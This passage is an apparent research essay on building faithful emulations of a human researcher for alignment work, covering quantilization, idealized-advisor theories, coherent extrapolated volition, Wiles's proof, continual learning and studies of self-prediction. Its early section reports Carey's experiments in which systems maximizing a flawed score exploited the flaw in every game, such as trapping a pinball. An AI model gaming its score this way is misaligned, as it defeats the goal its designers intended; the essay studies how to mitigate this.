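Selecting the best result is risky if the judge overlooks something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The paper it announces, by Jessica Taylor, proposes a more cautious method called quantilization, which ranks the possible actions by score and then chooses at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the highest. The actions in that fraction keep the relative probabilities they had before the ranking.

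Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes this as a compromise between imitation and optimization. If *q* is 1, the system simply imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the person might take. In between, the probability of any action *a* has a limit:

probability that the quantilizer does *a* ≤ (probability that the person does *a*) / *q*

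With *q* = 0.1, no kind of proposal becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for Ruth. Suppose one in a thousand of her proposals contains a subtle error that makes it look like a breakthrough, and the judge always ranks such a proposal first.

| How the team chooses a proposal | Average score, in standard deviations above her mean | Chance of choosing a false breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a single attempt | 0 | 0.1% |
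| Takes the best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.6% |
| Chooses at random from the top tenth | 1.75 | 1% |
| Takes the best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% |

Choosing at random from the top tenth gives nearly the same average score as taking the best of 16, with less risk. Taking the best of *n* also has a limit, since it can make an output at most *n* times as likely, but this limit is weak when *n* is large. With 1,000 proposals, choosing at random from the top 100 is much safer than taking the highest-scoring one.

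The quantilizer also has a guarantee about harm that the score misses. If this harm averages *k* for the person's own actions, it averages at most *k*/*q* for the quantilizer. This assumes that the score can miss harm but not benefits. Carey extends the result to cases where the missed benefits have a known upper limit. If they have no limit, wonderful proposals could offset terrible ones in Ruth's average, and the judge might favour the terrible ones. Carey shows that if both missed harm and missed benefits are unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

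Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, training them on recordings of people playing. Systems that maximized a flawed score exploited the flaw in every game. In pinball, for instance, the system trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than these systems in all three games, but they did substantially better than plain imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and could only approximate the ideal method.

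The limit also applies to the emulation's behaviour rather than Ruth's, so selection can make a small failure of fidelity much larger. If 2% of the emulation's proposals are of a kind Ruth would never write, and the judge rates them highly, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may choose one 20% of the time.

### Ideal advisors

The idealized self is the person as they would be with far more information, time and reflection than ordinary work on a problem would give them. Philosophers have mostly used this idea to say what is good for someone. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author, a person wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, so their actual desire is a poor guide to what is good for them. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that we look instead at what a person would desire if fully informed.

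But a fully informed version of a person has different needs from the actual person. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, while their fully informed self already knows and has no need to. Peter Railton therefore asked in 1986 what such a person "would want himself to want" in his actual situation. In 1994 Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, and expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Rosati (1995) calls theories like Brandt's and Railton's "Ideal Advisor" theories. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, differs because it is impartial and isn't a version of anyone in particular.

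Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind these theories: what is good for a person should be connected to what motivates her, and her informed motivations are better than her uninformed ones. An alignment team would similarly want an idealized Ruth's answer to still be Ruth's own, but better than the one the actual Ruth would give.

An idealized Ruth with full information would tell us little about Ruth herself. She would know the solution to the problem and advise writing it down, as would any other researcher who knew everything. To learn anything about Ruth, we would have to give her time and books but not the answer, and the result would depend on how much time and which books.

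### Can one person see every side?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full-information theories are unworkable. According to crazy88 and a co-author, one of his objections is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, so their idealized self from one year may disagree with their idealized self from the next. Picking one year seems arbitrary, and combining the views requires a rule for trading one off against another.

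Sobel's other objections start from the claim that we can judge some lives only by living them, which makes the order in which the advisor lives them matter. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. To get around this, the advisor might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be much like living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad.

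A milder version of this occurs in research, where the order in which someone learns things can affect their judgment. Suppose Ruth spends five years with physicists who study AI systems as if they were gases, and five years with linguists. If she starts with the physicists, she may think about everything in terms of temperature and pressure by the time she meets the linguists. If she starts with the linguists, she may regard the physicists as careless about words. Both versions of Ruth have the same information, but they could recommend different approaches.

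Software could avoid the need for amnesia by running several copies from the same starting point. crazy88 and the co-author consider combining their views through a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom, in which versions of a person who developed along different paths vote and trade with one another. But no member has lived every life, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of the paths would drive Ruth insane, a random selection would put the insane versions in charge.

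Another reply is to accept that the advisor will make some errors. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and points out that it assumes the advisor must never misjudge a life. Without that assumption, an advisor can have gaps in her experience and still be useful. This reply is good for a team that only wants sensible research advice. It is less helpful if the team defines fidelity as matching the idealized Ruth, because the team then needs to know which of several disagreeing Ruths counts as correct.

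### Why should she listen?

Rosati objected that the advisor may lose her authority over the person she advises. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, published under the same title, gives the example of a tactless woman who points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, but if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

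Rosati also doubted that such an advisor could exist. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, a person would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel similarly worried that the limits that idealization removes are part of why we value things as we do (quoted in Murphy 1999). If Ruth cares about small systems because she can hold only a few variables in her head, an idealized Ruth who can hold a million may lose interest in them.

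Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. If we instead give the person everything she is capable of knowing, the advisor remains someone she could become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information by including the person's own ideals among her motivations. If Ruth already wants to be more open to experiments, an advisor who is more open to them isn't a stranger. These replies make most sense for small changes to Ruth. Neither shows how much we can change her before she would be right to ignore the advice.

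*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) asks what justifies idealizing a person at all. We charge a watch's battery because a working watch is more likely to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we wouldn't have this reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them.

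Sobel had criticised full information himself, but he answered that a desire based on false beliefs isn't really for the thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours and varies the order, so that each flavour comes across accurately. Nobody has to know the person's favourite beforehand.

Which version of Ruth to emulate depends on the task. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on her, so when we ask for a proof, we have good reason to correct her mistakes and no reason to preserve habits that don't help her find it. If we ask whether a question is worth ten years of her life, we do have a reason to keep her tastes. But those tastes may depend on the order in which she learned things, and a tester can't erase the effects of one career before having her try another.

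### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a very powerful AI system. CEV is roughly "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The system would rely on the wishes that converge when it extrapolates them. CEV concerns humanity as a whole, but crazy88 and a co-author argue that it may require a similar extrapolation for each individual.

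A comment under crazy88's post describes the basic procedure. The AI system observes a person and builds an accurate model of how they make decisions. In the example of the glass, this model correctly predicts that the person will drink the bleach. The system then separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own better information, and runs the model again, which now predicts that the person would choose water. The system can also simulate the person thinking for longer or knowing themselves better.

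For Ruth, this procedure begins with an emulation of her as she is. If she avoids an experiment because she thinks it would take six months, the team can tell the emulation that it would take two days and see what changes. But her distrust of unproved assumptions could be either a mistaken belief to correct or a value to keep, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the team can't tell which from her behaviour alone. According to the comment, an accurate model of a person would also be very messy, and getting coherent values out of it would take more than replacing a few beliefs.

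CEV also assumes that a person's values eventually stop changing as they reflect. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* describes the assumption that, given enough time and resources to reflect, one person's values would converge on some utility function, which is a rule that scores every possible outcome. If Ruth's values instead keep changing, the answer depends on when the team stops her reflection. It could also depend on what she reads first.

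### A goal defined by centuries of thought

Christiano tried to make a goal of this kind precise in 2012. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, defines indirect normativity as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a version with a mathematical definition. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the steps:

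1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person spends centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Take the utility function that the person finally produces as the AI system's goal.

Nobody has to simulate the person's centuries of thought. We can estimate the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined, even though nobody can count them. The hope is that an AI system could similarly estimate what the person would conclude and act on the estimate. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

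The steps leave many choices open, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these are ethical choices. A hungry person thinks less clearly and is less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the experience of hunger may also be part of why people care about others who suffer. Somebody has to decide whether the person can go for walks, and how long to run the simulation. Over hundreds of years, each choice could have a large effect on the conclusion. The essay allows that the person's views might eventually settle, or that almost anyone might recognize the right utility function given enough time, but argues that neither is certain enough to stake the future on. It also raises Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it. If the person's conclusion is slightly wrong, an AI system that maximizes it could produce a very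 different world from the one they would have wanted.

A research emulation is less risky in this respect, because people can read its proposals before acting on them. But the objection about hidden choices still applies fully, because a team that gives the simulated Ruth a library full of physics has partly chosen her conclusion.

### Checking the three targets

We can check an emulation of the typical Ruth against held-out work, as long as that work comes from the kind of days we want to emulate. Checking an emulation of her best day takes more of her time. For the best of 16, she would need to do 16 short tasks of the same kind, let the judge choose the best, and repeat this often enough to compare her best results with the emulation's. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of her one-in-a-thousand proposals, the team would need about 3,000 attempts, which would take her 15 years at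 200 a year.

There is no idealized Ruth to compare the emulation with, so the team can check only small steps towards her. It could tell the real Ruth that the experiment takes two days, give her an afternoon to think, and see whether she changes her mind as the emulation did. But even an emulation that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time would get 500 independent steps all right less than 1% of the time. Errors may matter less than this suggests, because someone who makes a mistake while reflecting can notice and correct it, but that is an assumption about steps nobody has observed.

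The team could also show Ruth the idealized answer and ask whether she accepts it. But she may reject it because she hasn't thought about it for long enough, or accept it only because the emulation is persuasive.

### Does idealization keep the person?

To find out, the team could idealize several people. Suppose it also has emulations of Ruth's old experimental colleague and of one of the physicists, and gives all three more and more time to reflect on the same problem. If their answers converge, as Smith expected of fully rational people's desires, the team gains little by emulating Ruth rather than any other careful researcher. If their answers still differ, something personal has survived, perhaps her sense of which questions matter or how much proof is enough. Her departures from the other two, as defined earlier for individual fidelity, would show how much has survived.

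Moderate idealization may keep most of what the team wants. A rested Ruth who has an extra month and knows how long the experiment takes is still recognisably Ruth, and the real Ruth could say whether she agrees with this idealized version. Each further improvement makes the answer more trustworthy but harder to attribute to Ruth.

With language models, even this comparison could mislead. If all three person-models run on the same underlying model, their answers may converge because that model's habits increasingly shape them, rather than because good reasoning leads all three people to the same conclusion. A long reflection gives those habits many chances to affect the result, so what looks like Ruth's considered view may be what the language model would eventually write for anyone.

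## What if solving the problem would change the person?

A hard problem can take years to solve, and by the end the solver may have knowledge, methods and opinions they lacked at the start. Ruth's papers stop in 2021. If solving the alignment team's problem would have taken her six years and a new branch of mathematics, that ordinary work would have made her a somewhat different person from the one who wrote those papers, even without any reflection under ideal conditions.

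### How Wiles changed

Andrew Wiles left a detailed account of such a change. He proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from part of the modularity conjecture. This conjecture links elliptic curves, equations of the form *y*² = a cubic in *x*, to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) describes how he worked on the conjecture from the summer of 1986 until September 1994.

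Wiles already had experience with modular forms, which he had begun to study at Harvard in the late 1970s, according to the Abel Prize (2016) biography. But he says in Raussen (2016), *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that he had no prior insight into how the conjecture might work. He started from Iwasawa theory, a part of number theory that he knew well and that studies infinite towers of number systems. It helped him start but was not enough to finish the proof. The turning point came in 1991 from commutative algebra, the study of abstract number systems called rings. A paper that had struck him some years earlier suggested one way of comparing rings, and he already had another. He realized that he could recognize an important type of ring by checking whether the two gave the same value.

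In August 1991, Wiles learned of a method by a mathematician named Flach and dropped his own approach to the main remaining step. He announced a proof in June 1993, but reviewers' questions exposed a gap in the part that extended Flach's method. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) recounts how Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor first tried small corrections and then looked for other approaches. In September 1994, while trying to work out exactly why the extension failed, Wiles saw how to complete the approach he had dropped in 1991.

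Wiles's repair combined ideas from different times. A way of choosing infinitely many prime numbers came from his own work on Iwasawa theory. He did not notice the importance of the particular primes he needed until 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method, the approach that failed. He also needed a result that the mathematician de Shalit had explained to him at the 1993 conference. An emulation of Wiles as he was in 1986 would have lacked both the 1992 insight and de Shalit's result.

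| | When he began in 1986 | By late 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Iwasawa theory, elliptic curves, modular forms | Also the relevant commutative algebra, and the methods of Flach and de Shalit |
| Method | Adapts Iwasawa theory, working alone and in secret | Uses chosen primes in place of towers of number systems, and works with Taylor |
| Taste | Prefers arithmetic approaches, and wants a problem that produces good mathematics even if he fails | Still prefers arithmetic approaches, and later advises people to choose the problem they care about most |

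The evidence of a change in taste is the weakest. Wiles told Raussen that he had instinctively gone straight for an arithmetic approach, although the only cases of the conjecture then known had analytic proofs. He kept that preference. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, he says he put Fermat aside as a young researcher because he could have spent years getting nowhere, and that he has since learned to pick problems by how much he cares about them. But he had wanted to prove this theorem since he was ten, so success may have confirmed an old taste.

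### Three possible targets

A team that wants an emulation to work on a problem for years could mean three different things by "Ruth":

| Target | Which Ruth | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Ruth as she was in 2021 | Her writings up to 2021, with some held out for testing |
| Developing | Ruth after six years of work on the problem, starting in 2021 | Records of how she learned other subjects, and a description of what she would read and whom she would meet |
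| Later-dated | Ruth as she will be in 2027, after six years at the bank | Her writings and interviews from 2027 or, before then, a forecast of her life and her field |

The frozen target suits a question that Ruth could answer in two weeks. A later-dated target is no harder if the date has passed and she is alive and willing to talk. If the date is in the future, the team has to predict what will happen to her, including what other people will discover. A model asked in 1986 for Wiles's 1995 papers would also have had to predict the work of Flach and de Shalit.

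For a hard problem, the team presumably wants an emulation that develops as Ruth would while working on it. Published papers are poor evidence of that development. They leave out her failed attempts and contain little about how long she was confused or what she read to resolve the confusion. Wiles's introduction is unusual because it includes his wrong turns, and even he wrote it after he had the proof. Dated notebooks would be better evidence, as would tests of Ruth before and after she learned a new subject.

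Short tests can easily miss an error in how an emulation develops. Suppose Ruth has a 5% chance each month of giving up an approach that isn't working, and her emulation has a 10% chance. After one month, the chance of still trying would be 95% for Ruth and 90% for her emulation, a difference that is hard to detect. After three years, about as long as Wiles stayed with Flach's method, the chances would be 16% and 2%.

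### Changes that nobody can foresee

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains her two kinds of change. Your first taste of durian fruit is epistemically transformative, because it teaches you what durian tastes like and whether you like it, which no description could have done. Becoming a parent is both epistemically and personally transformative, because it also changes what you care about. Such experiences are hard to choose rationally because you can't work out beforehand how much you will value the result, and your preferences will have changed by then. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces part of the idea to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that big decisions escape rationality because they tend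 to transform the person who makes them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed one reply, which is to treat your future values like anything else you are uncertain about. You assign probabilities to the values you might end up with, using what you know about people who have already had the experience. Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about other people instead of her own point of view. Other philosophers have pointed out that a transformation can build up over years and need not involve a new kind of experience. A familiar experience can transform someone whose outlook has changed in the meantime. Wiles's last look at the failed argument fits this description quite well, because he had studied it for years but by then knew enough to see something else in it.

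Paul's argument applies only partly to intellectual change. Other people can tell Ruth that a theorem is true, and she can use it without proving it. They can't so easily give her the sense of which theorems are worth trying to prove that she would get from working in the field. Six years of that work might also change which questions she cares about, and so transform her personally.

Paul's worry about rational choice would apply to Ruth when she decided whether to take up the problem. The team only has to predict her, not make a decision about its own life, so Paul's objection to relying on statistics has little force against the team. But statistics about other researchers have a different weakness here, because they might show that most people who learn a new field come to prefer its methods without showing whether Ruth would be an exception.

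### Starting again with notes

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the emulated researcher from changing much. The proposal from the comments on Wentworth's post would do this by restarting her on the same date with her notes but no memory. In a more realistic version, the starting date moves forward with the date outside the simulation. Her values, tastes and habits are the same at each restart, so they can't drift over decades of simulated work. The model also never has to predict a Ruth much older than the one in the records.

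The notes record her results but leave out much of what she learned by getting them. Wiles told NOVA that doing mathematics was like exploring a dark mansion, stumbling around one room for six months or so before he found the light switch. If he had lost his memory every month, he might never have found it. Longer periods between restarts would help, but would also give the researcher more time to change.

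Reading the notes also takes time. Suppose each period lasts 30 days and produces notes that take a day to read. Ruth has 30 days for new work in the first period, 29 in the second, and none in the thirty-first. That gives her 465 days of new work in total, or about 15 months. Summarizing the notes would allow more, but she would have to know what to leave out.

She would also write down only what seemed important at the time. In early 1994 a colleague, Darmon, encouraged Wiles to reconsider his old argument. Wiles writes that he paid no heed, though the advice "surely left its mark". While presenting the argument in a lecture, he switched "almost unconsciously" to the primes that later made the repair possible. He might not have recorded either event in his notes. On the other hand, he kept believing in Flach's method for about a year after the gap appeared. Someone who read his notes without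 remembering how much effort he had put into that method might have gone back to the old approach sooner.

### Can a model learn to learn like a person?

The developing target requires an emulation that learns as Ruth would. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argues that training a language model to imitate people won't produce one. A person's brain changes over years of study, but a model's weights are frozen when training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effects of those years without changing its weights. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doesn't think it can imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field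 that is absent from the training data.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible learning process and find the right one. A real language model can't, because it computes each word in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before it produces the word. He imagines an experiment, which nobody has run, of training a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then giving it a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in the book, because it would have to understand matrices before the concepts that depend on them, but would start again from the same frozen weights at every word.

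One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself. Each explanation would feed the result of many layers of computation back into the first layer, and further training could teach the model to write explanations it can use easily. Byrnes answered that such notes would only be another textbook to learn from. If a student could send her notes back to herself before she had studied linear algebra, he argued, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn it. If he is right, this also counts against restarting Ruth with notes, at least when the problem needs new concepts. But Ruth could spend those weeks learning within each period, which his frozen model could not do.

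Another commenter blamed the architecture of current language models. A network with a large internal memory that it keeps updating could in principle learn over long periods, and it might learn how to do so by imitation. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but doubted that anyone could train such a network in practice.

The experimental evidence is thin. Researchers have trained models on the full history of a game-playing program's improvement, hoping that the models will learn how to improve. Byrnes objects that a model may only have learned the good strategies it saw near the end. He suggests cutting off the history while the program is still improving and checking whether the model goes on to discover better strategies. One commenter offered a paper as a counterexample, but later agreed that he had misread its graph. Another commenter built a small network that imitated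 50 rounds of a strategy for choosing among slot machines, and reported that it kept learning until round 100. This is some evidence against Byrnes's objection, though keeping track of which machine pays best is far easier than learning number theory.

Other researchers let the weights change. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. Training the student to match the teacher moves what the demonstration taught into the weights. Doc-to-LoRA, another method from 2026, uses a second network to produce changes to the weights directly. If such methods work over long periods, they could make a person-model much more useful. But the model would learn by a procedure its engineers chose, and it could master a new field without making Ruth's mistakes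 or acquiring her taste.

A defender of imitation has suggested fitting the learning procedure to people as well. Engineers would specify a large family of procedures and use records of people learning to find the one that matches. Byrnes accepts this in principle, but points out that even ambitious searches over learning procedures have involved only about 100 yes-or-no choices. The code for a whole procedure would involve far more. Perhaps most of those choices would be the same for everyone, and only a few would have to come from Ruth's own records. A brain emulation that also copied how the connections between neurons change would avoid the difficulty.

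### Would she endorse the steps?

If nobody can predict how Ruth would develop, the team might call a change in her emulation faithful when Ruth would endorse each step that led to it. This test seems to rule out the right changes. Ruth would presumably endorse the change if the emulation learned commutative algebra because the problem required it, but not if a software fault made it lose interest in whether its proofs were correct.

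But people can endorse steps in opposite directions. Wiles had good reason to drop his approach in 1991, because Flach's looked more promising, and to return to it in 1994, because he had found the missing idea. An emulation that had never heard of Flach could have kept to the old approach, and Wiles would probably have endorsed that too. Similarly, Ruth might come to trust experiments or distrust them depending on whose results she reads first, and might endorse every step either way. Both paths would meet the criterion, which doesn't measure how likely she was to take either.

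A test based on what the person would endorse can also rule out steps they would take. In February 1994 Wiles ignored advice to reconsider his old argument, so he would not have endorsed going back to it, yet he went back seven months later. He would never have endorsed the flawed step in his 1993 proof if he had seen the flaw, but a faithful emulation of him in 1993 might well have made the same mistake.

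Small steps can add up to a change the person would reject. Suppose Ruth relies on a result only if she is 99% sure of it, and each month she finds a plausible reason to lower this standard by one percentage point. After three years she would rely on results she was only 63% sure of. The Ruth of 2021 might have accepted each reason and still been appalled by the outcome, so the team should ask her about the outcome as well as the steps.

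It also matters when the team asks Ruth. Before she has learned the new field, she may not understand the later steps well enough to judge them. Wiles told NOVA that just to understand the error in his first proof, a mathematician would have to study that part of the manuscript for two or three months. Once Ruth has learned the field, she would judge the steps by standards she learned from those same steps, so she might approve of whichever path she had taken.

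Endorsement therefore works better as a veto than as a definition of fidelity. If Ruth is available, the team could show her the emulation's progress every month or so and stop if she objects to a change. Her approval would show that she finds the change acceptable, but not that she would have changed that way herself. She would also have to keep up with the new mathematics to judge it, which could change her too.

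## How well can people predict what someone would do?

When no record shows how a person would approach a problem, we can ask her, or ask people who know her or her work. Ruth could tell the alignment team whether she would look for a proof. Her old colleague could predict what she would do, and people who know her papers could judge whether an emulation's proposal looks like hers. Researchers have tested all three kinds of judgment, though mostly on choices and answers that take minutes.

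### Predicting one's own good deeds

People tend to think they are kinder than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether they are wrong about themselves or about their peers. In one study, Cornell students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a charity sale, and how many of their fellow students would. According to *Science Behind Holier Than Thou* (2010), a press account, about 250 students answered, roughly a month before the sale. The experimenters later checked how many had bought one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results along with those of similar studies:

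| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game instead of betraying them | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up a spilled puzzle when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick it up when in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

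People were somewhat too optimistic about others and far too optimistic about themselves. With the spilled puzzle, students realised that other people would help less in a group, where everyone waits for someone else to act, but thought that being in a group would make no difference to how much they helped.

Of the students asked whether they would buy a daffodil, 83% said they would, but only 43% bought one. Even if every buyer had predicted buying one, only 52% of the students who said they would buy a daffodil did so. Students were therefore right about themselves at most 60% of the time (the 43% who bought one, plus the 17% who said they wouldn't). Predicting that nobody would buy a daffodil would have been right 57% of the time.

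Predictions can be too high on average and still distinguish one person from another. People who say they will vote might be much more likely to vote than people who say they won't. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions about themselves correlated at 0.51 with what they did. Peers who knew only five facts about a person's view of the election did almost as well, at 0.48.

Dunning's explanation is that we expect circumstances to constrain other people, but our own intentions to decide what we do. Students who predict their own exam results rely too much on the mark they are aiming for. When they predict someone else's result, they rely on that person's past marks, which works better. So if Ruth says she would spend six months looking for a proof, the team should check how long she kept looking for earlier ones.

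The team can't correct for Ruth's optimism by subtracting a fixed amount from her predictions, because the error varies between groups. Children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as predicted. Much of this work comes from Dunning's laboratory, but Koehler and colleagues found a similar pattern with household budgets. People expected a service that monitored spending to help others but hardly help themselves, and it did help those who received it.

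### Harassment, racism and obedience

People make even larger errors about situations that would frighten or embarrass them. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Another 50 women came to what they believed was a real interview for a research job, and the interviewer asked 25 of them the same three questions.

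| | Women who imagined it | Women who experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Report the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Feel angry | 27% | 16% |
| Feel afraid | 2% | 40% |

About a third of the women in the real interviews asked the man why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions. The women who imagined the interview probably mispredicted what they would do because they mispredicted how they would feel. In the real interviews, women who were more afraid were less likely to confront him, while anger made no measurable difference.

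Even with a sample of only 25 women, the true refusal rate is very unlikely to be near 68%, because if it were just 11%, a sample that size would contain no refusals only about 5% of the time. One group of women imagined the interview and another experienced it, so the study can't show whether a woman who expects to object is more likely to do so than one who doesn't expect to.

*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by the psychologist Kerry Kawakami. Half of the 120 volunteers, none of them Black, sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and in some trials the white actor then made a racist remark. The other half of the volunteers only heard about the scene and predicted how they would react. Between 10% and 20% of those predicting said they would choose the white actor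 as a partner for a word task, but 63% of those in the room chose him.

A more vivid description didn't help. Of the volunteers who watched a video filmed from the participant's point of view, 17% predicted they would choose the white actor, compared with 73% who did so in the real situation. *Why Racial Prejudice Persists*, a Yale Alumni Magazine article that draws on one of the experimenters, John Dovidio, gives the second figure as 71%. If research is similar, giving Ruth a longer description of a problem might not make her much better at predicting what she would do.

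People can also be badly wrong about others when the situation is strange enough. Woodzicka and LaFrance recount that Stanley Milgram asked educated people how most people would behave if ordered to inflict harm. They predicted that most would disobey, but most of the participants in his experiments obeyed. The students who predicted daffodil sales had presumably seen many charity drives, whereas hardly anyone had seen a situation like Milgram's. Ruth's colleagues may predict her behaviour well on familiar kinds of problem but poorly on a kind that none of them has seen her attempt.

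Later studies support the general finding better than they support the exact figures. In a study described in Live Science's *Would You Stand Up to a Sexual Harasser?*, 83% of students thought they would confront the interviewer, but the study repeated only the imagined half of the experiment. *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019) reviewed the research and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them, though a review by Kawakami's own group is not an independent check. People can also underestimate these effects. *The Emotional Impact of Ambivalent Sexism* (Bosson, Pinel and Vandello, 2009) compared 188 students' forecasts with women's reports of real experiences. The students overestimated how bad hostile sexism makes women feel, but underestimated the effect of benevolent (patronising) sexism.

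### What other people know better

Whether a person or her friends know her better seems to depend on the trait. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people know better than others how anxious or optimistic they are, because others can't easily see their thoughts and feelings. She argues that people who know them well are better judges of their behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are, because people struggle to see their own behaviour objectively.

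Dunning lists several cases in which other people predicted how things would turn out for someone better than that person did. Roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did. Supervisors' and peers' ratings of trainee surgeons predicted the trainees' final exam results better than the trainees' own ratings did. Naval officers' peers were better than the officers at predicting who would get an early promotion.

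Experience doesn't necessarily cure overconfidence. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept making overconfident predictions. Playing bridge is more like research than buying a daffodil is, since researchers also practise a skill for years and see how their projects turn out. Ruth might know exactly how many of her attempted proofs have failed and still expect the next one to work.

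### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is incapacitated, doctors often have to rely on relatives to predict what the patient would have chosen. Under the rule of substituted judgment, the relatives try to make that choice, though there may be no single choice the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their proxies tried to predict the answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than others, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

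The 68% figure doesn't measure how much the proxies knew about the individual patient. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a stranger who predicted refusal for everyone would be right more often than the proxies were. The studies also scored the proxies against the patients' own predictions of what they would choose. A woman who says she would refuse a ventilator is imagining an illness, much as the students imagined the job interview. If her husband thinks she would accept one, the studies would count him as wrong, even though he may be right about what she would choose when ill.

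In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler explains that proxies have the most trouble when the patient's mental state has changed radically. People are also unsure what they would want if they had, for example, Alzheimer's disease. So both patients and proxies seem least reliable about situations furthest from the patient's experience. A problem that a researcher avoided throughout her career might be such a situation.

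*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) suggested predicting a patient's choice from what similar patients want, because relatives so often predict it wrongly. In a preliminary test, this was about as accurate as asking relatives. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed making the predictions more personal by training a language model on material the patient had produced, such as their writing.

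The statistical method could predict a patient's choices better than his wife of forty years, even though it uses only what men like him usually choose. That may be good enough for a hospital. The language model would be a person-model of the patient, so it would have to do better than the statistical method before anyone could say it had learned something about him. Its builders would have the same difficulty scoring it, because a patient who can no longer decide can't confirm the answer.

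### Picking out Dennett's answer

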